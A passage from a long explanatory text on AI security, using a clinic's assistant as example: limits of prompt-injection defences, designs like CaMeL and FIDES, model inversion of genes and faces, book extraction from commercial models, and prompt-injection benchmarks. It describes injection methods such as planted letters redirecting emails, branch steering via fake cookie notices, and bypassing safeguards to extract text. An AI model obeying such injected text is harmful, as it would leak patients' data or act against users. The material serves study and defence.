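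But a model can also use the position of a passage and the markers around it, not just single tokens. Pant and colleagues answer that position doesn't show who wrote a passage, and that an attacker can type the markers too. An application can delete typed markers from a letter before building the context, which weakens the second objection. The model would still have only a learned tendency to respect the genuine markers, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers can overcome such training. For whole passages, though, the proof assumes the overlap. The evidence for it comes from one small model, in which the two kinds of text moved apart in the early layers and partly converged again later.

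A more radical response is to build the label into the model. Pant and colleagues describe *ASIDE* (2025) as giving instruction tokens and data tokens different numerical representations from the first layer onwards, so that nobody can forge the label by typing. They accept that their theorem does not apply to such a design.

Pant and colleagues' next premise is that untrusted text affects the model's decision to act. A language model chooses each token through attention, a weighted sum over the tokens before it, and the letter's tokens have some weight in that sum. If they had none, the assistant could not tell the patient what is in the letter. However, the letter could influence the answer without influencing the action if designers blocked attention between the letter and whatever part of the model selects tools, or left the selection to ordinary software. Pant and colleagues exclude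 both designs from their claim, so the premise holds only where a single computation produces both the answers and the tool requests, as most models do today. The premise also suggests that their concession about *ASIDE* was generous, because even if an unforgeable label identifies the letter's words, those words still enter the computation and the model still has to learn to act on the label.

The last premise is that training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can paraphrase, translate or encode a request in endless ways. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new wording. This is true, as it is of any program that people check only by testing. But the proof concludes that the behaviour on a new wording will be wrong, which doesn't follow. In the paper's own small experiment, both models refused all five of the injections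 tried on them.

The theorem also does not cover everything its title suggests. Pant and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee that two wordings with the same meaning will always lead to the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory. An assistant that obeyed every instruction in every letter, however it was worded, would be perfectly consistent in this sense and still be open to prompt injection, so applying the result to prompt injection takes a further argument. The result does support the more modest claim that nobody can certify a model of the usual design just by training and testing it.

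How much that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and argues that finding attacks first and training against them makes real attacks harder and more costly. Willison scorns products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter at the clinic caught 95% of malicious letters and each attempt was independent, an attacker who sent 14 letters would have a better than even chance of getting one through. With a filter that caught 99.9%, she would need about 700 letters for the same chance, and the clinic would probably notice. The better filter is therefore worth having, but the attempts are not really independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it against every clinic with the same assistant.

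### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Ordinary computers once had a similar weakness. They keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to get their data run as a program. According to Pant and colleagues, engineers took about three decades to contain this with several layers of defence, including hardware that blocks anything stored as data from running. Researchers are now trying to build comparable defences for language models.

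*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The table applies four of the paper's simpler designs to the clinic.

| Design | How the assistant would work | What a malicious letter could still do |
|---|---|---|
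| Action selector | The model matches the patient's request to a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads the letter, and the application allows no others | Change the wording of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each letter and returns only "urgent" or "not urgent" | Get itself put in the wrong pile |
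| Context minimisation | The application deletes the patient's message from the context once the model has used it to choose a search | Everything it could before, since this guards only against text that the patient typed or pasted |

Willison's 2023 dual-model design lets an assistant do more with the letter while still keeping planning separate from reading. Suppose a patient asks the assistant to summarise a surgeon's letter and email the summary to her family doctor. A planning model, which has the tools, receives only her request. It calls a controller, which is ordinary software, to fetch the letter and store it as LETTER. The controller then passes LETTER to a reading model that has no tools, and stores the output as SUMMARY. Finally, the planning model calls the controller to email SUMMARY to the doctor, without receiving the text of the letter or the summary.

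This guarantees that nothing in the letter can add a tool call. Text in the letter can still make the summary false or insert a persuasive request to the summary's reader. The design is also laborious to build, and a single programming mistake that passes the letter's text to the planning model removes the protection. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad".

It can also fail when the patient asks the assistant to send her test results to the surgeon at the address given in the letter. If the letter is malicious, the reading model extracts the attacker's address, and the plan runs exactly as written but sends the results to the attacker. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because the letter contains a false fact rather than an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about poisoned tool arguments in general.

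CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this hole by tracking where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. The clinic could require that test results go only to addresses from its own directory. An address taken from a letter would be tagged with that source, so the software would block the email however convincing the letter was.

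The protection is only as good as the rules that somebody at the clinic writes, and a letter can still shape the text of any email they permit. CaMeL also checks the rules one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company whose security team must approve disconnecting any computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after the agent has done all the other work. Their extension checks every path through the program before anything runs, and sends a failing path back to the planning model for repair. To keep the check manageable, it assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python also make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

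Microsoft's system FIDES uses similar labels, and Costa and colleagues set out exactly what they can guarantee. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and has a list of permitted readers. Anything made from two pieces is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. If the patient, her doctor and a nurse may read her record, and the patient, her doctor and the surgeon may read the letter, then only the patient and her doctor may read a text based on both. FIDES can then enforce two rules:

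- The assistant may send a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents.
- It may take a consequential action only if the request for that action, including its details, depends on trusted data alone.

The clinic can relax the rule on actions for chosen details. For example, it can let a letter supply the body of an email but not its recipient. FIDES also lets the planning model send the reading model a yes-or-no question. Because the answer can only be "yes" or "no", a malicious letter can make it wrong but cannot use it to pass a new instruction to the planning model.

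The guarantee, which Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, covers data that the system passes along directly, but not what an observer can work out from the system's choices. If the assistant books a visit to an outside kidney unit only when a blood test is abnormal, the booking need not contain the result, but anyone who sees it can guess the result. The guarantee also leaves out what the timing and length of messages can reveal. A stronger guarantee exists, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive. It would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret, so the clinic could hardly book anything.

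Some tasks fit none of these designs well. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that one sequence of tool calls can complete whatever the data contains from tasks in which the right steps depend on the data. "Email me the letter" is the first kind, and "arrange whatever the surgeon recommends" is the second. A planning model has to read the letter to know what the surgeon recommends, but the rule on consequential actions then stops it from arranging anything. The clinic can handle some of these tasks by listing the likely follow-ups in advance and having the reading model choose one. For agents that are supposed to do anything a user asks, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reliable guarantees are unlikely with the current kind of language model. The clinic could instead ask the patient to approve each action, but Willison expects that people would soon click "OK" on everything.

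The drawbacks are greater still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a planning model write the whole plan without seeing the screen, so it had to include a branch for every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for agents whose tools have fixed meanings, such as "send email". The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

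A fixed plan still prevents an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can steer the agent into a branch the plan already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, for example, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement and wait for the agent to click on it. Rules like CaMeL's help little here, because the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) merges five candidate plans into one, which recovers some of the tasks that a single plan would miss. But a merged plan has more branches that an attacker can try to steer the agent into.

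## Laboratory tests of reconstruction and copying

Anna's case used invented figures. Fredrikson and colleagues tested how well model inversion works on real patients, using warfarin records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. These records were already public, without names, but they resembled those hospitals keep private. The researchers fitted a dosing formula to 2,644 patients and set aside another 853 for comparison.

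### Genes from warfarin doses

Like Anna's employer, the attacker knows the formula, the dose and some background facts, and has to guess a gene. For VKORC1, one of the two genes that matter for warfarin, patients fall into three groups, and always guessing the largest group is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time. A statistical model that the researchers built from the records just to predict this gene did only about five percentage points better, so an attacker with the formula but not the records lost little accuracy.

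For the other gene, CYP2C9, about 75% of patients share the most common combination, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model was right more often than guessing that combination every time. The same formula can evidently expose one gene but not another, so the clinic would have to test each sensitive attribute separately.

The attack did slightly better on the 2,644 patients whose records were used to fit the formula than on the other 853. For VKORC1, the gap was about three percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 4%, but in its results that figure is for a different measure, which weights rare and common variants more evenly.) The researchers also found a gap, on average, when they divided the patients differently 100 times, so it is probably not due to chance. But it is small compared with the 22-point gain over guessing, and an attacker would get most of that gain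 even against a patient who had never been in the study.

Fredrikson and colleagues then added differential privacy. At an ε of 1 or less, the attack on the noisy formula did no better on members than on other patients, and at ε = 1 it beat guessing by only five points for VKORC1. At ε = 20 it worked nearly as well as without protection. A second technique, which releases a noisy version of the data and lets others fit a formula to it, revealed more about VKORC1 than the noisy formula did at every ε the researchers tried.

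To test how the noise would affect patients, the researchers simulated 90 days of treatment. Each simulated patient started on the standard 10 mg dose, a dose from the ordinary formula or a dose from a noisy one, and later clinic visits corrected the dose as usual. At an ε of 5 or below, the noisy formulas generally raised the risks of death, stroke and bleeding, in the worst case by 26% compared with the standard dose. The standard dose is then the better choice for both safety and privacy, because it ignores genes and so reveals nothing about them. Patients seemed to benefit from a noisy formula only at an ε of 20 or more, which provides little privacy.

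They based their advice to restrict access to such models on this result, which comes from simulated patients and techniques available in 2014. They did not rule out that later techniques might strike a better balance.

### Survey answers and faces

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, published a year later by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, tested the warfarin attack on decision trees, models that sort people by a series of questions. The trees were built from lifestyle surveys and were available to the public on a commercial website. The attack did badly. On one survey, it would have wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year.

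However, the website also let people download some trees with a count of how many respondents had followed each path. An attack that used these counts produced no false positives among respondents to either of the two surveys tested. It was far less precise about people who had not taken part. The argument that inversion is only science has some force for warfarin but is much weaker here, because the people most exposed were the survey respondents.

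The same paper contains the first well-known reconstruction of faces. The researchers trained three small networks to recognise 40 people, using seven of the ten black-and-white photographs they had of each person. Given only a name, the attack searched for an image that the network would confidently assign to that name. Each class in a face recogniser is one person, so even a "representative" picture of a class is a likeness of that person.

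Paid workers then saw each reconstruction and either picked the person from five photographs or answered that the person was not there. For the simplest network, they were right about 75% of the time, and workers who had proved good at the task were right about 95% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The two more complex networks produced blurrier faces, and workers identified them less accurately, though still at least twice as well as chance.

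Most of these attacks used the networks' internals. The researchers also tried one with queries alone, using the confidence scores the model returned. This took about a minute against the simplest network, but they estimated that a single face would take 50 to 80 days against the other two. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognisable, though the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

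### How many of the faces are real likenesses?

Researchers now attack much larger networks and often report success rates above 90%. Since people can't inspect every reconstruction, researchers usually test them with a second face-recognition model, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. An attack counts as a success if the second model identifies the reconstruction as the intended person.

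In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue that this judge is easy to fool. The attack looks for any image that the target model assigns to the right person, and some of these images look nothing like that person. A judge that learned the same task from the same photographs tends to make the same mistake. To test this, the researchers collected reconstructions that did not resemble their targets, and three judges still gave the intended name to between 74% and 98% of them. When the researchers assigned names at random to ordinary photographs of strangers, the judges gave the same name less than 1% of the time.

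They then replaced the judge with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, which was given each reconstruction beside four real photographs to judge whether they showed the same person. They re-examined 27 set-ups, mostly attacks on faces. None reached 80% success with the new judge, and one fell from 91% to 28%. Success depended heavily on the public pictures from which the attacker had learned what faces look like. One attack succeeded about 80% of the time when those pictures came from the same celebrity collection as the private ones, but only 45% to 55% when they came from elsewhere. When an attacker's generator was trained on museum portraits, the success rate was 73% as measured by the usual judge and less than 2% as measured by Gemini.

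Gemini also makes mistakes. In a comparison with human verdicts, it accepted 15% of the reconstructions that people had rejected. In a separate check on 215 images, it accepted 23%, while the usual judge accepted 44%. The 44% is a serious overcount, but it is much lower than the most striking figures in the paper, some above 90%, which treat Gemini's verdict as the truth. Those figures may therefore somewhat overstate how bad the usual judge is.

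In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer made the opposite criticism of the same tests in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They argue that the tests report too little leakage because the usual attack searches poorly, especially when a defence interferes with the search. Small changes to the search raised measured leakage on a standard collection of celebrity photographs by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. Across two collections, measured leakage rose for 25 of the 26 models they attacked with one network design. The exception used a method that nobody proposes as a practical defence, because it deliberately makes a model easier to deceive.

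They also scored the reconstructions with a second judge, which they had trained to resist small deceptive changes to an image and so rely more on visible features. The table gives the share of reconstructions each judge assigned to the right person.

| Target model | Usual attack, usual judge | Usual attack, second judge | Stronger attack, usual judge | Stronger attack, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
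| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| Defence that makes the model overconfident | 10.5% | 6.9% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Defence that plants decoy patterns | 40.1% | 23.2% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Trained to resist deceptive images | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 94.2% |

The first row helps explain how both papers can be right. A reported success rate depends on how well the attack searches and how lenient the judge is. For the undefended model, the second judge cuts the rate from 82% to 46%, much as Ho and colleagues would expect, and the stronger attack brings it back up to 76%. The errors from the usual test's weaker attack and more lenient judge nearly cancel for this model, but not for the overconfident model, where the usual test gives 10.5% and the stronger attack and second judge together give 47.6%. Anyone choosing between defences by their published scores could therefore easily pick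 the wrong one.

In the last row, the usual judge makes the opposite mistake, missing more than half of the likenesses that the second judge recognised. Smith and colleagues do not assume that either judge is correct. Their second judge was also trained on the same private photographs as the target, so Ho and colleagues' objection may still partly apply. Showing the stronger attack's images to people would be a better test. The underestimate is partly specific to one attack. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to another attack, leakage rose for only three of 13 models, although that attack had already reached 98% against the undefended model.

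Nearly all these figures are for an attacker who has the model's weights, a good image generator and a large set of similar faces. The targets are celebrities, and in one of the two collections each appears in about 30 photographs. The conditions would be different for a clinic that had trained a model on one photograph per patient, or for an attacker who could only send queries to the model.

### Copying a model from its own reconstructions

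Armies have reason to worry about attackers who have a model's weights, because an enemy may capture the device the model runs on. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, looked for ways to measure this risk and found a handful of frameworks that mentioned inversion, all designed for other attacks. They built a tool that reconstructs images for each class a model recognises and scores what an enemy could do with them. One score measures whether an independent classifier recognises the images, and two others measure whether a model that can describe pictures can identify the classes from them. For the last score, the tool uses the reconstructions to help train a copy of the target model and checks how well the copy does the target's job.

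On a collection of everyday images in ten classes, the network with the highest overall risk had the reconstructions that captured the classes least accurately. The describing model could still identify the network's purpose, which raised the average. That ranking may be right for an army, since the purpose of a captured model is itself a secret, but it would mislead a hospital that cares only about its patients' scans.

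The copies' performance tended to fall as the number of reconstructed images per class rose from 10 to 100. Shumaker and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The employee at the partner hospital would train a copy on the API's scores rather than reconstructed images, so the result is at best a rough guide to how well that attack would work.

### Whole books from language models

Text is easier to judge than faces, because anyone can compare a model's output with the original. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues began this line of research in 2021 with GPT-2. In the test that has since become standard, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and count a success if it continues with the other 50 word for word.

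*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold some trace of it, and the passage has been extracted if it appears in the model's output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. By 2025 researchers had extracted an entire Harry Potter book, more than 300 pages long, from Meta's openly published model Llama 3.1 70B.

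Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against this, and outsiders have much less control over how these models write. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of each book the models reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards on the other two. This took about 20 times as many attempts with GPT-4.1 as with Claude, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter.

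*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text, although Claude produced almost all of two books. They had mainly picked books that Llama had memorised heavily, and for each model they used the settings that extracted the most text. The results therefore show what was possible with these models in 2025, but they don't rank the companies or estimate how much of an average book a model would repeat.

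Tests on famous novels are also a poor guide to the risk for the clinic's patients. Copies and quotations of such novels are all over the internet, so a model may be trained on the same sentences many times, while a patient's message to reception probably appears only once in the clinic's data.

### Telling memorisation from a good guess

The clinic fine-tuned its language model, and fine-tuning can bring out text that a model learned earlier. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning ChatGPT and then extracting pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three leading models reproduced much more text after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full text. Given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of a book by the paper's main measure.

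Cooper accepts that some of this is real extraction, because the longest matches run to hundreds of words, but rejects the main measure because it counts any match of five words or more, while the usual minimum is about 37. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any competent story about a kitchen. The prompts are another problem, because each contained a detailed summary about half as long as the original passage, with events in the same order, and may have revealed some of the wording. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but this does not remove subtler hints.

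The models also gave 100 answers to every summary, so they wrote roughly 100 times as many words as the book contains. A matching phrase anywhere in this text counted for every place it occurs in the book. The obvious check would be to run the same procedure on a book the models could not have seen. The paper does not include this check, so Cooper cannot tell whether the headline figures are somewhat too high or mostly wrong.

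Cooper is not neutral, having helped develop rival measures and write the study of commercial models, but the missing comparison is a fair objection. The answer also matters outside the field, because would-be plaintiffs have asked Cooper about citing the paper in copyright lawsuits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two US cases found that training on books can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. A German court has ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

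In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn the missing comparison into a formal test. They illustrate the problem with a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given sentence. Its inventors had used it to produce a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and took this as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues got the same model to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training had ended. The method therefore cannot show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have done so.

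Their test gives each passage a score for how readily the model produces it. It then scores N similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages with an equal or higher score) / (N + 1)

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its assistant has memorised a particular message from a patient. It could compare that message with 999 similar ones that arrived after training ended. If four of them score at least as high, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the clinic had decided in advance to accept a 1% risk of a false alarm, it could conclude that the assistant had memorised the message.

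A message that passes, or something very similar, must have been in the training data, so the test is also a form of membership inference. Cooper and colleagues tried it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Given the start of a passage from its training data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in about 7.5% of cases. For comparable passages that were not in the training data, the figure was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just correct predictions.

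The 1% limit applies to each passage separately, so someone who tested 10,000 unseen messages would expect up to about 100 false alarms. The guarantee fails if the two sets of passages differ in some way other than membership. New Wikipedia articles, for example, may be harder to predict simply because they describe new events, and the test would then overestimate memorisation. Messages to a clinic's reception probably change less from year to year, though a new booking system or an epidemic could cause the same problem.

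### From the laboratory to a running service

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a passage without having to generate it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 30% chance, it will produce the whole passage about seven times in 10²⁷ attempts. Yet for some books, Cooper and colleagues could count 50-token passages as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, because the model was even less likely to produce comparable text it had not been trained on.

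No website visitor could extract such a passage by asking for it, so Cooper and colleagues now call a passage extractable only if it passes their comparison and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. The clinic's model might hold a patient's message that no visitor will ever see. Someone who had stolen the weights and already had a copy of the message could still confirm that it was in the training data, which alone would harm some patients.

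A commercial service can also change after researchers test it. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, possibly for unrelated reasons, but the procedure still worked on some systems. All four models now have successors, each of which would need its own test.

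A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. The defence that makes a face recogniser overconfident seemed to work very well until somebody searched more carefully. Cooper and colleagues warn that if a passage of text does not pass their test, the model may still have memorised it in a way that another prompt would bring out. Similarly, if a clinic hires someone to attack its assistant and they extract nothing, the clinic has learned mostly that the attacks that person tried did not work.

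However, researchers usually know what they are looking for. Ahmed and colleagues began with the opening words of each book and compared the output with the published text. A thief who wants the clinic's messages may have neither the opening words nor the original text. If the assistant completes half a sentence with a telephone number, the thief cannot tell without calling it whether the number is a patient's or invented.

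## Laboratory tests of prompt injection

A malicious letter can in principle steer the clinic's assistant. Researchers measure how often such attacks work by building a simulated workplace where mistakes cause no real harm. For the clinic, they would set up a mock mailbox, appointment book and records database, and ask the assistant to summarise a referral letter for an invented patient. The letter would contain text telling the assistant to email the patient's records to a stranger. The researchers would then check separately whether the summary was correct and whether the assistant sent the records.

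The agent can do both the legitimate task and the attacker's, in which case the patient has no reason to suspect anything. It can also do neither, if the planted text confuses it. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. They usually measure utility without any attack as well, because a defence that made the agent refuse every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

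### From prepared inputs to working agents

In 2024, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues released InjecAgent, an early large benchmark (a standard set of tests) for indirect prompt injection. They tested 30 agents on its 1,054 cases. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that InjecAgent scored agents on prepared inputs and did not have them work through a whole task with tools.

AgentDojo, from 2024, imitates office software, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack, and an agent's actions change what is in them. It combines 97 legitimate tasks with hostile goals to make 629 tests, and later versions have more than 900. In one test, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email an outsider. An ordinary program then checks the mock mailbox to see whether the email went out. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection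 Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) prefer this check to having a language model judge the outcome, partly because it separates actions the agent really took from those it only made up.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent resisted, or that it could not do what the attacker wanted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) ran part of AgentDojo on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 58% of the Slack tests and 19% of the banking tests, but in none of the office tests. In the office test that the paper traced step by step, the model read the planted text and went on answering the user's question. But when asked directly, it could achieve only three of the six hostile goals, so some of the attacks would have failed even if the model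 had tried to carry them out.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of hostile text, which researchers call a static attack. Defence designers can read this text in advance, and a filter can score very well just by recognising its style. A real attacker whose first message fails can write a different one. A 2025 study tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to them. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, although it had been near zero for most of them in the original evaluations.

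That study assumed a powerful attacker who knew each defence in full, and people often helped to devise the attacks. Ma and colleagues wanted an automatic test with a more ordinary attacker. This attacker can plant text where agents will read it and count how often it works, but does not know which defence is in place or exactly what the user has asked. A language model uses those counts to revise the text. Ma and colleagues tried this on ten defences and five models. The table gives four of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

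| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injected text and removes it before the agent reads it | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | The same, with a different detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to clean the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions, and also uses a model to look for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

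PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on all five models, so it would have looked like a complete solution on the older kind of test. Its failure rate against adapted attacks depended on the model it protected. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adapted attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in 0.3% of cases, so almost any defence will look good on that model, even one that does nothing.

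The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, especially against weak defences. Ma and colleagues required the new text to differ from every starting text, so the program could not reuse an original that already worked well. Their figures are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. In earlier research on image classifiers, published in 2020, researchers broke thirteen defences even though the designers had already tested them against adapted attacks.

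Hofer and colleagues compared two automatic ways of adapting an attack. One uses the target model's weights to search for effective strings of text. The other has a language model write and revise readable messages, using only the target's responses. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the readable messages succeeded 45.2% of the time and the strings 24.1%, even though the attacker with the weights knew far more about the target. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to an unstable search, which didn't find good strings within a reasonable amount of computing. As with the reconstructed faces, having the weights doesn't remove the need for an effective search.

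They also found that strings developed on small open models did not work on OpenAI's GPT-5. This is some reassurance for a clinic that uses a leading commercial model, since an attacker cannot simply develop an attack on a small free model and reuse it. However, messages written by stronger attacking models were more effective, except when the attacking model's safety training made it refuse to help. Attackers as well as defenders can therefore expect better tools as models improve.

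### When the user leaves the decision to a document

Average rates hide a large difference between tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. A request to change an address to a specified new one leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and payee to be read from the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list lets whoever wrote the list choose the actions.

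With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified tasks, 63.9% of tasks that left details open and 87.5% of tasks that left the action open. Detectors seemed to remove this difference, but it returned with an adaptive attack. PIGuard then let through 17.3% of attacks on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on those that left the action open. Detectors look for text that reads like an instruction to the agent, but when the user has asked the agent to work through a list, an attacker's request can pass as another entry.

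Defences that restrict actions kept attack success at or below 11% in all three groups, partly because two of these defences limited the agent to read-only tools on many tasks that left the action open. At the clinic, such a defence would probably block the surgeon's follow-up test as well as the attack.

Ma and colleagues think people typically use agents in this loose way, because spelling out every detail would defeat the purpose of delegating. If so, a benchmark of mostly precise requests will show lower rates than users would experience.

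### Attacks that ask for a slightly wrong answer

Most benchmarks test hostile goals unrelated to the user's request. At the clinic, planted text might tell the assistant to advertise a website while explaining a blood test. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *On Task, Off Track* that models might learn to reject such obviously unrelated instructions while still obeying text that asks for a plausible answer with a mistake in it, such as fasting for two hours when the surgeon wrote 12.

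Their benchmark, NTBench, starts with legitimate tasks. For each task, a language model proposes answers that are close to a correct one but wrong or harmful, and pairs each answer with an instruction that asks for it. For example, the user of a banking agent wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. The ordinary attack tries to change the user's password, while NTBench's attacks try to make the agent schedule the payment for the wrong day or raise it to 51. The researchers insert the instruction but leave the correct information in place, so the agent sees both.

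The test attacked each of seven models three times per task, using the same instructions for every model and no adaptation. An attack did not count if the model made the same mistake without it. The table gives the share of language tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents and completing code, in which at least one of the three attacks succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
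|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears six times as safe as Claude Opus 5 on the ordinary test, but it gave the attacker's wrong answer much more often. On code completion, no attacks with unrelated goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but 56.6% of those seeking a wrong answer did. Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model specially trained against prompt injection, evidently learned to resist unrelated goals much better than small falsehoods.

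Agents that act through tools resisted attacks somewhat better, though the pattern was the same. On AgentDojo, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, depending on the model, while attacks that sought a wrong answer or action succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4%. This comparison is less exact because attacks with unrelated goals had to change something in the mock environment, while the others only had to make the agent request the wrong action.

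Some of the answers labelled "wrong" were acceptable. Three experts who reviewed a sample agreed with about 91% of the "wrong" labels in the language tasks and 87% of the "harmful" labels. Errors on that scale can't explain a jump from 0.4% to 33%. A more serious problem is that the model writing the attacks could see the user's request and a correct answer. An outside attacker who writes to the clinic has to guess what the patient will ask, though that may not be very hard for a referral letter.

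Gong and colleagues also do not show that these attacks would help someone with a particular goal. A thief who wants patients' records gains nothing when the assistant misstates the fasting time, but the attacks might greatly help someone who wants to hurt a patient or alter a payment.

### The rates that developers publish

AI developers have begun to report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's system cards contain the most detailed figures, many of which come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs tests for several developers. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that a single strong attack got past that model 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rates for some competing models were as high as 92%.

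For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic broke the rates down by the kind of software the agent used, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. VentureBeat cited one set of results in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, and the safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

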